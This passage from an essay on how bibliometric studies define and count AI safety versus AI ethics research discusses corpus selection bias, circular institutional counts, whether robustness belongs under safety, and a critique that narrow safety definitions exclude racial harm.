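Both of these studies chose papers by their content, and the language models saw only titles and abstracts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, chose papers differently for its comparison of 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to safety, so the researchers started from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work from 35 labs and from individual researchers. The labs include Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Redwood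 Research, METR, the UK AI Security Institute, and several university groups.

Using a corpus built partly from a list of organizations to determine which organizations produce safety research would be circular, because being on the list affects how many of an organization's papers the corpus contains. Suppose a field has 1,000 safety papers, 300 from listed organizations and 700 from everyone else. If a researcher collected 90% of the first group from the organizations' websites and found 20% of the second in databases, the corpus would have 270 papers from listed organizations and 140 from others. The listed organizations' share would appear to be 66% instead of 30%. Adding more papers from the same websites would increase the error.

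Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare research topics and report no institutional shares, so they don't make this mistake, but their selection of papers could still affect the comparison. In Silva and Oduro's data, about two thirds of ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language-processing conferences, and almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML were about privacy. An ethics corpus taken only from FAccT and AIES misses that technical work, so the two fields may look more different than they are.

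The narrow definition could have a subtler form of the same problem. Silva and Oduro took it from the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish and from research agendas, including one by Anthropic's alignment team. They classified papers without looking at affiliations, but a definition based partly on what companies regard as dangerous may fit the companies' own research better than other research.

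### What should count as safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory wrote its own broad definition because it found no authoritative one. Including robustness fits historical usage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper to which Roytburg and Miller trace the technical field, listed safe exploration and robustness to changed conditions among its five problems. A count that excludes such work on present systems therefore omits part of an early agenda for the field. Unreliable systems can also hurt people without being highly capable, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists malfunctions as one of its three groups of risks. If Leech is right that some work on current systems will help with much more advanced ones, a narrow definition will also miss part of academia's contribution.

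Riedel left robustness papers out of the 2020 database because almost anyone who builds an AI system wants it to work, whatever they think about its wider risks. The case for a separate reliability class is similar. Silva and Oduro want to keep general gains in reliability from counting as safety, and they cite a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", the practice of presenting ordinary improvements as progress on safety. The matched set has more reliability papers from the broad safety group (736) than narrow safety papers (580). If a count by institution merges the two, a sector's share will depend more on reliability than on narrow safety.

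Even a narrow definition includes some product research, since 398 of the 2,182 papers that meet it are on alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 (1.3%) are mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk.

Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition to criticize it. They argue that it excludes racial harm, and that this exclusion reflects whose suffering people count as a catastrophe rather than how severe it is. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representing all of humanity. Most developers' frameworks require action if a model could help make weapons or escape control, but not if it discriminates against Black people in housing or employment. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions that cover discrimination, from the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere.

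The study found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in the abstract and none names Black communities. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in the language of safety. Some of the 254 concern harm caused by safety measures. For example, filters for toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English, yet researchers present such findings as ethics.

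The first result follows partly from the rules, since Silva and Oduro told the model to put most work on social bias in the ethics class. They acknowledge this and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the class labels. One of these, the number of safety papers that mention race, clearly does. The other two are better evidence. The model recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its class, and 55% of the race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers.

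This evidence supports the claim that researchers seldom treat racial harm as a safety problem. Counting papers can't show whether they should, because that depends on values. Putting papers in a separate ethics class needn't imply that their subjects matter less, and Silva and Oduro themselves warn against absorbing research on race into the safety field on that field's existing terms.

Merging the classes would also change what a count by institution measures. Silva and Oduro's final set has 4,226 ethics papers, so ethics would make up 66% of a combined total. Universities led in ethics and bias in Strauss and colleagues' comparison, so a merger would probably raise their share even if nobody's research had changed. Publishing separate sector shares for safety, reliability and ethics would be more informative, because readers can't recover them from a single total.
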